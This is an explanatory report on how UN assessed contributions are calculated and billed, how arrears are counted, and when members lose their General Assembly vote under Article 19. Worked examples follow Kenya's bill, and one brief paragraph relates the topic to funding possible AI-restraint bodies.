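# UN assessed contributions, arrears and the loss of General Assembly votes

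## What UN members owe and who decides it

The United Nations cannot levy taxes, so it relies on money from its 193 member states. Some of that money is compulsory. Each state that joins accepts a duty to pay a fixed percentage of budgets that the members approve together, and these payments are called assessed contributions. The percentages are set by a formula based mainly on national income and range from 0.001 per cent to 22 per cent of the UN's regular budget. A member that owes two years' worth of assessed contributions can lose its vote in the General Assembly, where every member has one vote. The penalty does not apply in the Security Council or the UN's other main bodies (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

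The latest evidence is mixed on whether compulsory dues with so mild a penalty can sustain a body that its largest payers may come to dislike. In September 2026 the United States, which had paid very little since January 2025, sent $725 million for the regular budget, according to Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026). A UN spokesman quoted by the Thai news site RYT9 in *สหรัฐยอมจ่าย 725 ล้านดอลล์ให้ UN หวังรักษาสิทธิออกเสียงใน UNGA* (2026) said the payment removed the risk that the United States would lose its vote in 2027. The threat of losing its vote may have prompted the payment, but the country still owes more than $4 billion.

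The question matters beyond the UN because governments may one day want to fund AI restraint in the same way. AI restraint here means an agreed limit on developing or deploying advanced AI that binds states or firms. An inspection body would check whether they keep to the limit, and an enforcement body would penalise those who break it. Both bodies would need staff and money every year, and some of the money would come from the states whose firms they had to inspect or penalise.

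### Article 17 and the power to apportion

Under Article 17 of the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, the General Assembly considers and approves the budget. The same article requires that the expenses "shall be borne by the Members as apportioned by the General Assembly" (quoted in the United Nations' *About Finance and Budget*), so no single state sets the total or its own share. *United Nations Issues* (2024), by the US Congressional Research Service, describes paying that share as a legal obligation that a country accepts when it becomes a member.

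Most budget decisions pass by consensus. If there is a vote, according to the same paper, a decision needs a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, and each country has one vote whatever it pays. By the percentages in the United Nations' *Assessment of Member States’ advances to the Working Capital Fund for 2025* (2025), 136 of the 193 members, more than two thirds, each owed less than 0.1 per cent of that year's regular budget, and together they owed about 2.3 per cent. The United States and China, with one vote each, together owed 42 per cent.

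In principle, then, states that pay almost nothing could adopt a budget against the wishes of those who pay nearly all of it. In practice the Assembly usually seeks consensus, which lets a large payer hold up a deal until it gets some of what it wants. But consensus sometimes fails, as it did on 30 June 2026, when the Assembly voted on money for the UN Interim Force in Lebanon. The United Nations' *General Assembly Endorses New Methodology for Unspent Funds* records 137 votes in favour and four against, including that of the United States. The resolution set aside $446.4 million for the year. Despite its vote, the United States' share comes to about $117 million, based on its peacekeeping rate of roughly 26 per cent.

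### Assessed and voluntary money

Nearly three quarters of the wider UN's money is voluntary rather than assessed, according to Human Rights Watch. Governments choose whether to give, how much, and increasingly for which activity. UNICEF (the children's fund) and the World Food Programme depend on these contributions. Some offices use both kinds of funding, such as the UN human rights office, which gets about 60 per cent from voluntary contributions and the rest from assessed dues, through the regular budget.

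A member that stops paying its assessed dues still owes them, and the debt stays on the UN's books until it pays, whereas a donor that stops giving voluntary money breaks no rule and owes nothing. This legal difference matters considerably for an organisation that has to do unwelcome work. Since January 2025 the United States has ended most of its voluntary contributions and left most of its dues unpaid, but only the unpaid dues count towards the loss of a vote. For an office that has to cover its payroll this month, however, both kinds of missing money have much the same effect.

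The UN also has 15 specialised agencies, such as the World Health Organization, which run their own budgets and charge their own dues. The Congressional Research Service notes that some use the UN's table of percentages and others use their own formula.

### Three streams of dues

A member receives separate bills for three kinds of expense.

The first is the regular budget, which covers the calendar year and pays for the Assembly, the Security Council, the Secretariat (the UN's permanent staff), the International Court of Justice, political missions and human rights work. The 2026 budget is about $3.45 billion, according to Scoop's *General Assembly Approves $3.45 Billion UN Regular Budget For 2026*.

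Peacekeeping costs more than the regular budget. The Assembly approved $5.1 billion for the twelve months from 1 July 2026, a tenth less than the year before. The Security Council decides whether a mission exists and for how long, while the Assembly raises the money, normally through a separate account for each mission, so every bill requires a decision from each body. For example, a United Nations assessment sheet for the Disengagement Observer Force, which operates between Israeli and Syrian forces, covers only January to June 2026 and cites an Assembly resolution on the money and a Council resolution on the mandate. China's net bill for those six months was $8,772,378. Members' percentage shares also differ from those for the regular budget, because the five permanent members of the Security Council pay extra for peacekeeping.

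International criminal tribunals form the third and smallest stream. The courts for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia have closed, and a successor body, the International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals, handles their remaining work. Members still owed $91 million on these accounts at the end of April 2026.

### One bill through a year

Kenya is a useful example because it is neither very large nor among the states that pay the minimum. Its share of the regular budget is 0.037 per cent. Under the United Nations' *Rules of procedure*, the Committee on Contributions, made up of 18 experts from different countries, advises the General Assembly on dividing the expenses "broadly according to capacity to pay". The Assembly decides the shares by adopting a table called the scale of assessments, which it usually leaves unchanged for three years. The United Nations' *Regular budget and working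 capital fund* sets out the elements of the present scale, which runs from 2025 to 2027. Kenya's percentage for 2026 was therefore settled before the 2026 budget was known.

Secretary-General António Guterres first asked for a 2026 budget of $3.715 billion, then in October 2025 reduced the request to $3.238 billion and warned of a "race to bankruptcy", as Global Issues' *UN faces ‘race to bankruptcy’ as Guterres unveils sharply reduced 2026 budget* (2025) reported. The 21-member Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions examines each proposal and recommends changes. Its members are supposed to be independent experts, but diplomats told Human Rights Watch that those from China and Russia in effect follow their governments' lead.

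Members bargain over the budget in the Fifth Committee, the Assembly's committee for administration and money, on which all 193 of them sit. As they finished, the UN's Controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, told delegates that in autumn 2025 the Secretariat had to put together a whole budget in under six weeks and answer thousands of questions about it. On 30 December 2025 the Assembly adopted a final figure about $200 million above Guterres's reduced request. allAfrica's *'Need for UN Has Never Been Greater,' UN Chief Says* (2026) reports that on 13 October 2026 Guterres proposed $3.3 billion for 2027.

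Once the Assembly has voted, the Secretariat works out what each member owes and sends letters in early January. The sum is a little more than a percentage of a total. The 2025 assessment allows the whole calculation for Kenya:

| Item, 2025 | US dollars |
|---|---|
| 0.037 per cent of $3,729,027,200 | 1,379,740 |
| Less Kenya's credit from staff assessment | −122,386 |
| Plus a small peacebuilding charge, at Kenya's peacekeeping rate | +1,850 |
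| **Contribution for the year** | **1,259,204** |
| Top-up of Kenya's advance to the Working Capital Fund | 17,500 |

The UN deducts a staff assessment from its employees' pay in place of national income tax and credits the proceeds to members' bills. The United States taxes its citizens' UN salaries, so the UN uses the American credit, $72.8 million in 2025, to reimburse those employees for the tax. Members also advance money to the Working Capital Fund, a $250 million reserve, in the same proportions as their dues. Kenya's share had risen under the new scale, so it had to add to its advance.

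Kenya's bill for 2026 was $1,177,142, about 6.5 per cent less than the year before. Payment was due within 30 days, by 8 February. The United Nations (2026) lists Kenya's payment as received on 9 February, one day late. Fifty-five members met the deadline, and 143 had paid in full by 1 October, leaving 50 that had not.

### Late, withheld, or short of cash

Writers on UN finances often use terms for unpaid money loosely, and differences in definition alone can produce very different totals for the same year. Unpaid assessments are everything the UN has billed and not yet received, including the current year's dues. Kenya's whole bill was an unpaid assessment in mid-January, although it was not yet due. Arrears are dues still unpaid after their due date, so Kenya was in arrears for one day in February. Some writers use a later cutoff. Pew Research Center's *How the United Nations is funded,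 and who pays the most* (2025) counts a debt as arrears only if it is still unpaid on 1 January of the following year, and Kenya was never in arrears by that definition.

Withholding is narrower because it depends on motive. A state withholds when it could pay but chooses not to, in order to register an objection or win a concession. Since the mid-1990s, the US Congress has often refused to pay more than 25 per cent of peacekeeping costs, while the UN has gone on billing at a higher rate, and the unpaid difference is withholding. The US has also long paid part of its regular dues only after its fiscal year begins in October, but that is lateness. Other states are willing to pay but cannot, because they are poor or because banks will not carry the transfer. Russia's delegate raised the banking problem in June 2026 and blamed sanctions, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves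 Landmark Decision to Ease UN’s Chronic Liquidity Crisis*. A ledger records only that the money is missing in each of these cases, so the reason has to be found in other sources.

A cash shortage is another kind of problem, which concerns how much money the UN has in the bank on a given day. An organisation with a budget of $120 million, for example, might spend $10 million a month. One large member owes $40 million and pays on 1 December, while the other members pay the remaining $80 million in January. The organisation's dues cover its costs for the year exactly, but the $80 million runs out at the end of August, and it has no money for the $30 million of salaries and rent due from September to November. A reserve as large in proportion to its budget as the UN's Working Capital Fund was in 2025 would hold about $8 million, enough to cover a little over three weeks.

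In May 2026 the UN's head of management, Catherine Pollard, told the Fifth Committee that the regular budget had enough cash to meet its legal obligations only until the middle of August, according to the United Nations' *Member States Must Pay Assessed Contributions in Full, on Time* (2026). Members had owed that budget $2.8 billion at the end of April. The UN has limited reserves beyond its Working Capital Fund. By October 2025 it had already borrowed the whole Fund and expected to turn next to its Special Account, after which only surplus cash from the closed tribunals remained (United Nations, 2025).

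Managers who see a shortage coming cut spending early by freezing hiring, delaying contracts and leaving posts empty. Until this year, the UN's financial rules then made the next year's shortage worse. Suppose the large member in the example never pays, and the organisation gets through the year by spending only $80 million. Under a rule roughly as old as the UN, it would have had to treat the unspent $40 million as a surplus and credit it against members' future dues, although the money had never arrived. On 30 June 2026 the Assembly agreed to a four-year trial in which the UN returns unspent funds only if it has received the cash. Ramanathan, the Controller, compared the decision to plugging some of the holes in a boat that was close to sinking. The decision did not reduce what members already owed.

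## How the assessment formula turns national income into a bill

Kenya has about 0.11 per cent of world income and owes 0.037 per cent of the UN's regular budget. UN statisticians calculate the second figure from the first with a formula that they apply to all 193 members at once. Annex II of the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Contributions* (2024) breaks the formula into ten steps. The annex describes the scale for 2022–2024, but the General Assembly kept the same method for 2025–2027 in the United Nations' *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024), the resolution that fixes the current percentages. The UN has used this method for nine consecutive scales, beginning with the one for 2001–2003.

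The percentages must add up to 100, so relief for one state raises another's bill. Much of the formula, and most of the argument about it, concerns which states pay for that relief.

### Measuring income

The calculation starts from gross national income, the total a country's residents and companies earn in a year at home and abroad. Governments report the figure in their own currencies. The UN's Statistics Division converts it to dollars, averages it over several years and works out each member's share of the total for all members (step 1).

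It does this twice, once over three years (2020–2022 for the present scale) and once over six (2017–2022). The Division then runs each set of figures through the rest of the formula separately and averages the two results at the end (step 10). The Assembly agreed to this in 2000 as a compromise between members who wanted a short period, which reflects a war or a slump sooner, and members who wanted a long one, which smooths out sudden changes. Because 2020, 2021 and 2022 count in both runs, each carries roughly a quarter of the total weight, against a twelfth for each of the three earlier years. The Division told the Committee on Contributions that the choice of period affects the outcome more than any other element, and that no choice is technically better than another.

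Dues for 2027 will depend on national incomes from five to ten years earlier. Some of the income data are estimates. The Division had to estimate 2022 income for 36 members, though for most of them it could work from official output figures. In 1995 a working group of governments agreed that a broader measure, which adds net transfers from abroad such as remittances, would in theory better reflect capacity to pay, but by June 2024 only 65 members had supplied that figure for 2022.

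Currency conversion can change a country's bill considerably even when its output in local currency has barely changed. Between 2017 and 2022 Japan's output grew slightly in yen but fell by 2.7 per cent a year in dollars, which helped to cut its assessment from 8.033 to 6.930 per cent. The Division normally uses market exchange rates, and the Committee looks for cases where these give absurd results, such as when a country's dollar income per head has grown much faster or slower than the world's. In 2024 the Committee selected seven countries for review. For three of them, Iran, Lebanon and Venezuela, it replaced the market rate with one that adjusts for the difference between local and American inflation.

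Step 2 is an allowance for debt. For countries below the World Bank's high-income line, the Division subtracts 12.5 per cent of total external debt from each year's income, on the assumption that a country repays its debts over eight years. A country with an income of $80 billion and external debts of $40 billion, for example, gets a deduction of $5 billion, so the formula treats its income as $75 billion. The Division then recalculates every member's share of the smaller world total, which slightly raises the shares of states that get no deduction. The United States' share rose from 24.976 to 25.283 per cent. The debt step shifts less than one percentage point in total, but it can greatly reduce the share of a heavily indebted state. Mozambique's fell from 0.017 to 0.009 per cent.

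### Relief for low income per head

India's economy is larger than Canada's, but its people are far poorer, and a formula that looked only at the size of economies would charge India more. The low per capita income adjustment deals with this. The Division first works out average income per head across the whole membership, which serves as the threshold (step 3). For the present scale it was $11,897 in the three-year run and $11,473 in the six-year run. The Division then calculates each state's own income per head after the debt deduction (step 4) and reduces the share of every state below the threshold (step 5):

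reduction = 80 per cent × (1 − income per head ÷ threshold)

Suppose a state has 1 per cent of debt-adjusted world income, and its income per head is 80 per cent below the threshold. The formula reduces its share by 80 per cent of that shortfall, or 64 per cent. Its share therefore falls from 1 per cent to 0.36 per cent, which lowers its bill for the 2026 regular budget of $3.45 billion from $34.5 million to $12.4 million.

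The relief shrinks as a country's income per head rises. A state with half the threshold income has its share cut by 40 per cent, while one just below the threshold gets almost no reduction. Kenya's income per head, $1,945, is about a sixth of the average, so this step cut its share by two thirds.

About 130 states benefit, and their relief totals 7.9 percentage points. Since 1979 only states above the threshold have made up the difference, in proportion to their incomes (step 6). This raised Japan's share from 5.568 to 6.595 per cent. Before 1979 all members shared the cost, so some states slightly below the threshold paid more than they received.

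The United States is well above the threshold but takes no part in step 6 because of the 22 per cent ceiling, which comes later in the calculation and applies to no other state. If step 6 added three points to the American share and took it to 28.3 per cent, the ceiling would bring it back to 22, and other members would have to absorb 6.3 points instead of 3.3. Those members include India and Kenya, so states that had just received relief would pay for part of it. Excluding the United States from step 6 keeps the whole cost with the other states above the average.

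### Floor, cap and ceiling

Each run ends with three limits. No member owes less than 0.001 per cent (step 7), which comes to $34,500 on the 2026 budget. In the latest calculation, this floor raised the rates of 14 states and slightly lowered those of other members. No state on the UN's list of least developed countries owes more than 0.01 per cent (step 8). That cap helped only eight of the 45 countries on the list, but some of them gain a lot. Bangladesh, for example, would owe about 17 times as much without it. Members other than the United States and those at the floor make up the difference.

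Finally, the ceiling holds the United States at 22 per cent (step 9). All other members, except those at the floor or under the cap, share the excess of 3.283 points. Poorer states therefore help pay for the ceiling, though they pay nothing towards the relief for low income. This step raised India's share from 1.055 to 1.106 per cent, adding about $1.8 million a year to its bill. The imaginary state with 0.36 per cent would finish at about 0.38 per cent and owe $13 million.

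The table follows eight members through the calculation for 2025–2027. The figures are percentages and combine the two runs.

| Member | Share of world income | After debt | After low-income relief | After floor | After cap for least developed | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 24.976 | 25.283 | 25.283 | 25.283 | 25.283 | 22.000 |
| China | 18.448 | 18.354 | 19.319 | 19.316 | 19.374 | 20.004 |
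| Japan | 5.500 | 5.568 | 6.595 | 6.594 | 6.614 | 6.930 |
| India | 3.153 | 3.112 | 1.052 | 1.052 | 1.055 | 1.106 |
| Brazil | 1.864 | 1.809 | 1.343 | 1.342 | 1.346 | 1.411 |
| Bangladesh | 0.460 | 0.455 | 0.169 | 0.168 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Kenya | 0.111 | 0.107 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.037 |
| Tuvalu | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

### The scale for 2025–2027

The United States, China and Japan together owe 49 per cent of the regular budget. Germany follows with 5.692 per cent, the United Kingdom with 3.991 and France with 3.858.

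China's share has changed most among the large payers. It rose by almost a third, from 15.254 per cent in the previous scale to 20.004 per cent, which adds about $164 million to its bill for the 2026 budget. Its share of world income rose by only about a tenth over the same interval. The rest of the increase came mainly from the threshold. In the three-year run, China's income per head passed the membership average, so China stopped receiving relief and began paying for other states' relief. In the six-year run, it remained just below the average. Taking the two runs together, its income per head was $11,683 and the world average was $11,685. If China is above the average in both runs in the next scale, its share will probably rise again, even if its economy grows no faster than the world's.

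Russia crossed the same threshold in the three-year run, and its assessment rose by 12 per cent although its share of world income hardly changed. Argentina fell below the threshold in the six-year run while its share of world income was shrinking, and its assessment dropped by almost a third.

The Assembly adopted the scale on 24 December 2024. According to the United Nations voting record, 157 members voted for it and five voted against (Belarus, Comoros, Nicaragua, Russia and Sudan), with two abstentions and 29 members not voting. The United States and China both voted in favour, although the United States was at the ceiling and China faced a much larger bill than before.

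Russia had already forced a vote in the Fifth Committee over the data used in the formula, not the formula itself. The United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves $3.72 Billion Budget for 2025* reports that the Russian delegate complained of double standards in the collection of statistics and proposed an amendment, which failed by 67 votes to 21. The Committee on Contributions had had a similar dispute that June. One member wanted the calculation to accept Russia's recent census and to move the figures for Mayotte, an island under French administration, from France to Comoros. Another member replied that the census included people in Crimea, which the Assembly regards as Ukrainian. Disputes over territory can affect dues because the formula uses income per head, which depends on population.

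### The peacekeeping scale

Peacekeeping bills are based on the regular scale but differ greatly from it. Since July 2001 the Assembly has sorted members into ten levels, from A to J. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, says a state's level depends on its income per head and whether it has a permanent seat on the Security Council. The United Nations' *Implementation of General Assembly resolutions 55/235 and 55/236* (2024) lists every member's level and rate for 2025–2027, and the rates show the size of each discount.

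| Level | Members | Compared with regular rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | The five permanent members of the Security Council | About 19 per cent more |
| B | Most other rich states, such as Japan and Germany | Same, with a few exceptions |
| C | Brunei, Kuwait, Qatar, Singapore, United Arab Emirates | 7.5 per cent less |
| D | None at present | – |
| E | Five states, including Greece and Slovakia | 40 per cent less |
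| F | Eight states, including Hungary and Oman | 60 per cent less |
| G | Chile, Croatia, Panama, Poland | 70 per cent less |
| H | Costa Rica and Seychelles; Bulgaria and Romania have volunteered to pay more | 80 per cent less |
| I | Most developing countries, including Brazil, India and Kenya | 80 per cent less |
| J | Least developed countries | 90 per cent less |

The permanent members cover all the discounts through a surcharge, which UN documents call a premium. In 2025 the discounts came to 9.8 percentage points, which raised the five states' combined share from 51.9 to 61.8 per cent. Each state's rate rose by the same proportion, the United States' from 22 to 26.1584 per cent and China's from 20.004 to 23.7851 per cent. The US rate is therefore above the 25 per cent at which US law often caps payment. The rates for 2026 and 2027 are very slightly lower, because Czechia and Estonia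 are losing their discounts in stages.

Most of the relief goes to middle-income countries. Level I accounts for 7.5 of the 9.8 points, and the least developed countries for less than 0.2, since their regular rates were already close to zero. Level A members, by contrast, pay the surcharge whatever their income per head. Argentina and China have similar incomes per head, but Argentina pays a fifth of its regular rate and China pays more than its full rate. China's gross share of the bill for the Disengagement Observer Force for the first half of 2026 was $9.05 million, including a surcharge of about $1.4 million. At a rate of 0.0074 per cent, Kenya's gross share of the same bill would be less than $3,000.

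The usual justification for the surcharge is that the permanent members have a special responsibility for peace and security. Any one of them can also veto a mission or its renewal.

Bargaining has also affected the discounts. The Bahamas, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia belong to level B but receive a 7.5 per cent discount for this scale period only. The chair of the Fifth Committee and the president of the Assembly announced this as an understanding when members adopted the rates, and the permanent members pay for it. The discount lowers Saudi Arabia's share by about 0.09 percentage points, or roughly $4.7 million a year on a peacekeeping budget of $5.1 billion.

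These rates show what states owe, and they add up to 100 per cent regardless of how much states pay. Between July 2025 and the end of April 2026, the United Nations issued peacekeeping bills for $5.3 billion and received $3.8 billion. Nobody could have predicted that gap from the scale. The United States paid very little during a period when it had the highest rate in both the regular and the peacekeeping tables. Resolutions are good evidence of what members agreed to charge one another, but only the UN's accounts show who paid and when.

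### What counts as a fair share

Members agree on the principle of capacity to pay but disagree about how to measure it. If each state's final share of the regular budget is compared with its share of world income, the burden is heaviest on rich states other than the United States. Japan, Germany, France and the United Kingdom each owe about 26 per cent more than they would if the budget were divided in proportion to income, and China owes 8 per cent more. The United States owes 12 per cent less, Brazil 24 per cent less and India 65 per cent less.

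Some members of the Committee on Contributions think that a state's share of world income is too crude a starting point and want income per head to count for more. Others think it already counts for too much, because the relief reaches countries that are not poor. In the six-year run, the threshold for relief was $11,473, while the World Bank counts a country as low-income only below about $1,053. Of the 133 countries that received relief in that run, 106 were middle-income, and about a third of the relief went to the upper half of that group. Critics of the debt deduction similarly point out that most of its benefit goes to upper-middle-income countries, some of which are themselves large lenders. Its defenders reply that many developing countries still have heavy debts and that the deduction measures a real limit on what they can pay.

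The technical case against the threshold itself is stronger. A small rise in income per head can mean that a state stops receiving relief and starts helping to pay for it, as partly happened to Russia and China. The threshold also moves with the world average, so a country's bill depends on how quickly other countries grow. The Committee has discussed spreading the cost of relief over all members, which would make the jump smaller, and fixing the threshold in real terms, so that countries would pass it as they became richer. Defenders of the present rule reply that the average reflects economic reality and that many developing countries already pay more than they did.

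Another proposal would limit how far any state's rate can exceed its share of world income. Under the previous scale, most states above the threshold paid about 30 per cent more than their income share. The Division has tested a limit of 20 per cent, which opponents say would cancel part of the relief for poorer states. The excess has since fallen to about 26 per cent without a limit, probably because China now helps to pay for the relief.

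The ceiling has fewer defenders. In December 2024 Egypt's delegate, speaking for the African Group, called it an "aberration" that benefits only one country. The ceiling was almost 40 per cent in 1946 and 25 per cent from 1974, and the Assembly lowered it to 22 per cent from 2001 after a deal with the United States. Its cost to other members depends on how the American economy compares with the rest. It moved 8.5 percentage points onto other states in the 2007–2009 scale, less than one point in 2016–2018 and 3.3 points now. Even the latest figure understates the American discount, because the United States is also exempt from paying for low-income relief. The best argument for a ceiling is that no organisation should depend too heavily on one member. The UN's cash shortage since 2025 supports that argument, but it also suggests that relying on one member for 22 per cent is still dangerous.

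Another dispute is whether to convert incomes at market exchange rates or at purchasing power. Rent, food and services usually cost less in poorer countries, so market rates make those countries look poorer than their living standards suggest. Using purchasing power would raise the measured income of India and China and shift dues towards them, to the benefit of Japan and Western Europe. But governments have to pay most of their dues in dollars, which they buy at market rates however low their domestic prices are. Market rates therefore seem the better guide to what a government can pay abroad, although they expose members to currency swings like Japan's. The present formula adjusts for prices only where a market rate is clearly wrong.

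None of these changes would settle how much influence should go with payment. Paying more gives a state no extra influence in the Assembly, and large payers can object that this lets others spend their money. Small states can reply that dues work like an income tax, under which people who pay more do not get extra votes, and that even a small bill can be large relative to a state's income. Tuvalu's share of world income rounds to 0.000 per cent, and the 0.001 per cent it owes is at least double that share. The peacekeeping scale links money with power most closely, because the states that can veto a mission pay extra for it. Even there the link is loose, because Russia has the same veto as China but its peacekeeping rate is about a tenth of China's.

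The Assembly accepts that the formula could be better. In its 2024 resolution, it asked the Committee on Contributions to review the method and report in the autumn of 2027, in time for the next scale. It made a similar request in 2021, gave the Committee no recent guidance on what to change, and then adopted the old method again.

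## What Article 19 says and which states have lost their vote

The scale of assessments fixes what each member owes. Under Article 19 of the Charter, a member in arrears "shall have no vote in the General Assembly" if its debt equals or exceeds the contributions due from it "for the preceding two full years". The Assembly may still let such a member vote if it is satisfied that the failure to pay results from "conditions beyond the control of the Member".

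These words do not settle when an unpaid bill becomes arrears, which bills count, or whether anyone must decide that a member has lost its vote. Members have answered those questions mainly through practice, which the UN records in its Repertory, a series of studies on the articles of the Charter. The United Nations' *Article 19*, one of these studies, covers the second half of the 1990s, when the Committee on Contributions examined the method in detail.

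### Which debts count

Unpaid peacekeeping dues count towards the Article 19 threshold along with unpaid regular dues. A state can therefore reduce the arrears that could lose it its vote by paying only for the missions it supports.

When applying Article 19, the UN counts an unpaid bill as arrears only from 1 January of the following year. If Kenya had not paid its January 2026 bill, the debt would not have counted until 2027. The two "full years" are calendar years, so on 1 January 2026 the test compared everything a member still owed from 2025 and earlier with its dues for 2024 and 2025.

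The comparison slightly favours the debtor, because the UN counts arrears net of credits, such as the one from staff assessment, but counts the two years' dues gross. Kenya's net bill for the 2025 regular budget was about 9 per cent below its gross share. If Kenya skipped two such bills, it would owe about $2.52 million, below the threshold of $2.76 million, and would keep its vote.

The UN's legal office advised the Committee in the 1990s that the Assembly could change this method by a simple resolution. The Committee considered testing members twice a year, starting the year on 1 July, and comparing net debts with net dues. In 1999 it postponed the whole question. The Secretary-General still used gross dues in his 2025 letters.

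### What a debtor keeps

A member whose arrears exceed the threshold keeps its seat and can still speak. In October 2025, Afghanistan's delegate protested from the Assembly floor that his country could not vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Endorses Awaza Political Declaration of Commitment to Landlocked Developing Countries*.

The penalty applies only in the General Assembly. Gabon lost its Assembly vote in January 2023 but kept voting in the Security Council, where it was serving a two-year term, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Lebanon, South Sudan Lose UN Voting Rights Over Dues*. A permanent member would also keep its Council vote. Eugene Chen, who writes the newsletter casquebleu, pointed out in *Is the U.S. at risk of losing its vote at the UN?* (2025) that the United States would still have its veto. The veto matters more to the five permanent members than the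 one vote in 193 that each has in the Assembly.

### Whether the loss is automatic

The wording suggests that a debtor loses its vote automatically unless the Assembly acts, because it says the debtor "shall" have no vote but the Assembly "may" let it vote. Recent practice is consistent with this. The Secretary-General writes to the Assembly's president with the names of members over the threshold and the minimum payment each must make. The president draws attention to the letter, and the Assembly takes note of it without voting on whether to apply the penalty. When a member pays, the Secretary-General sends an addendum and the member can vote again.

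The timing of exemptions is stronger evidence that a debtor loses its vote without a decision by the Assembly. The United Nations Repertory describes the penalty as running from 1 January, although the Committee on Contributions does not normally meet until June. A member that asks for an exemption can therefore be without a vote for months, even if the Assembly eventually agrees that it could not have paid. The Committee discussed giving every applicant a temporary exemption, but concluded that this would weaken Article 19 and prejudge the requests. The wait and the proposed temporary exemption would not make sense if the Assembly had to vote before a debtor lost its rights.

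UN officials take the same view. In January 2026 the Secretary-General's spokesman, Stéphane Dujarric, told reporters that the loss of a vote comes from the Charter and is "not a decision of the Secretary-General" (China Daily, 2026). But the rule still depends on members being willing to observe it. In 1964–65 the Assembly avoided voting altogether so that it would not have to apply Article 19 to the Soviet Union and others.

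### The arithmetic of staying just below the line

Suppose a state's dues are the same every year, and call that amount *a*. Ignore for the moment the small difference between gross and net. The state loses its vote when its arrears on 1 January reach 2*a*. If it starts the year owing *A* and pays *p* during the year, it will owe *A* + *a* − *p* on the following 1 January, and to keep its vote it needs

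*A* + *a* − *p* < 2*a*

A state with no debts can pay nothing in the first year and almost nothing in the second. By then it owes just under 2*a*, and it must pay about *a* every year after that to keep its vote. The table shows this for a state whose dues are $1 million a year.

| Year | Payment during the year | Arrears on the next 1 January | Vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | $1 million | Yes |
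| 2 | A few dollars | Just under $2 million | Yes |
| 3 | $1 million | Just under $2 million | Yes |
| 4 | $1 million | Just under $2 million | Yes |
| 5 | Nothing | Just under $3 million | No |

Article 19 thus gives a state a reason to keep its debt from growing beyond two years' dues, but no reason to reduce it further. The state can skip almost two years' payments once, and the UN may never get that money back. Chen similarly calculated in casquebleu that once the United States' debt came close to the limit, the country would have to pay roughly a full year's dues every year after that to keep its vote.

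A state that has lost its vote can regain it at any time by paying enough of its arrears. If it has skipped five years, it owes 5*a* and needs to pay a little over 3*a*, all of which was already due. The only penalty for waiting is missing votes in the meantime, so a state that expects no important votes has little reason to hurry.

The UN does not charge interest either. The Committee on Contributions observed in the 1990s that loss of the vote was then the only sanction for non-payment, and recent figures suggest that late debts still do not grow. *Letter dated 17 February 2025 from the Secretary-General* (Guterres, 2025) lists the minimum payments for nine states. Four of them were still over the threshold in *Letter dated 3 September 2025 from the Secretary-General* (Guterres, 2025). Their minimum payments had all fallen slightly, Venezuela's from $115.70 million to $115.62 million, whereas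 interest would have raised them. A permanent debt of almost 2*a* is therefore an interest-free loan. It saves a government that would otherwise borrow at 5 per cent about a tenth of a year's dues every year.

The UN credits each payment to a member's oldest debt. This helps a state that wants its vote back quickly, because every dollar it pays reduces the arrears that count this year. But the current year's bill is still unpaid, and it joins the arrears on the next 1 January. Sharon Birch, a spokeswoman for the Assembly's president, described the oldest-first rule to the Azerbaijani news agency Report, in *Venezuela, eight other countries lose voting rights at UN General Assembly* (2026). Article 19 compares amounts, so a state with four years of old debt could pay every new bill on time and still have no vote. According to the same article, Birch also said that what matters is the absence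 of any payment for two years, which is too simple.

Changes in the budget affect the calculation less obviously. A state at the limit owes its dues for the last two years. By the following January it will have one more bill, and the threshold will have moved forward to cover that bill and the one before it. To stay at the limit, the state has to pay the older of its two original bills, so in effect it pays every bill two years late.

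This makes a shrinking budget harder on a debtor near the limit. For a state with a constant 1 per cent share of the regular budget, gross dues were $37.3 million in 2025 and $34.5 million in 2026, and would be $33 million in 2027 under Guterres's proposal. If the state began 2027 at the limit, it would have to pay $37.3 million that year to keep its vote in 2028, which is $4.3 million more than its 2027 bill. When the budget grows, a state can owe more and still keep its vote. A state whose economy collapses can also lose its vote, because a cut in its assessment lowers the threshold but doesn't reduce its old debts.

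### How a state gets an exemption

A member that wants an exemption must write to the Assembly's president at least two weeks before the Committee on Contributions meets. The Committee's experts review the request and advise the Assembly. The Fifth Committee then drafts a resolution, and the Assembly adopts it. An exemption usually lasts until the end of a session, in September, and does not cancel any debt.

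The Committee asks for evidence on government revenue, foreign exchange, debts and any trouble the state has had meeting its other obligations. In the 1990s it considered drawing up guidelines but doubted that one set could fit every case, so it decided to judge each request on its circumstances and on precedent. Over the five years that the United Nations Repertory covers, 18 members asked for permission to vote, nine of them at least twice. They blamed economic difficulties, political instability, natural disasters or a combination of these. After a special session of the Committee in early 1996, the General Assembly exempted Liberia and Rwanda. It did not exempt Georgia, but welcomed Georgia's promise to make its minimum payment within a few months.

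The procedure can be slow. Bolivia was over the threshold by February 2025, but the Assembly did not exempt it until 14 October. Sao Tome and Principe already had an exemption, but it expired when the new session opened on 9 September. The country apparently had no vote for five weeks, until the resolution that exempted Bolivia also restored its vote.

That resolution left out Afghanistan, whose delegate complained that this was the second year in a row. He argued that his country's political, social and economic troubles were beyond its control, and blamed the Taliban for many of them. The refusal is hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of Article 19, though the Committee can also refuse a request for insufficient evidence. Afghanistan needed to pay less than $450,000.

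### Payment plans and three repeated exemptions

An exemption lets a member vote but does not reduce its debt, so the Committee also encourages members over the threshold to agree multi-year payment plans with the Secretariat. To reduce the debt, a plan must schedule payments each year that exceed that year's dues. In 2024 the Committee recalled that several members had completed such plans, and it again asked the Assembly to encourage others to submit one.

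Sao Tome and Principe shows how difficult this can be for a very small state. In September 2025 it needed to pay $785,653 to get below the threshold. Its regular dues, at the minimum rate, are about $34,500 a year, so the payment equals more than twenty years of dues. Spreading it over ten years would more than triple what the country has to pay the regular budget each year. In January 2021 it needed to pay $829,888, according to Africanews (2021), so the amount fell by only about 5 per cent in over four years.

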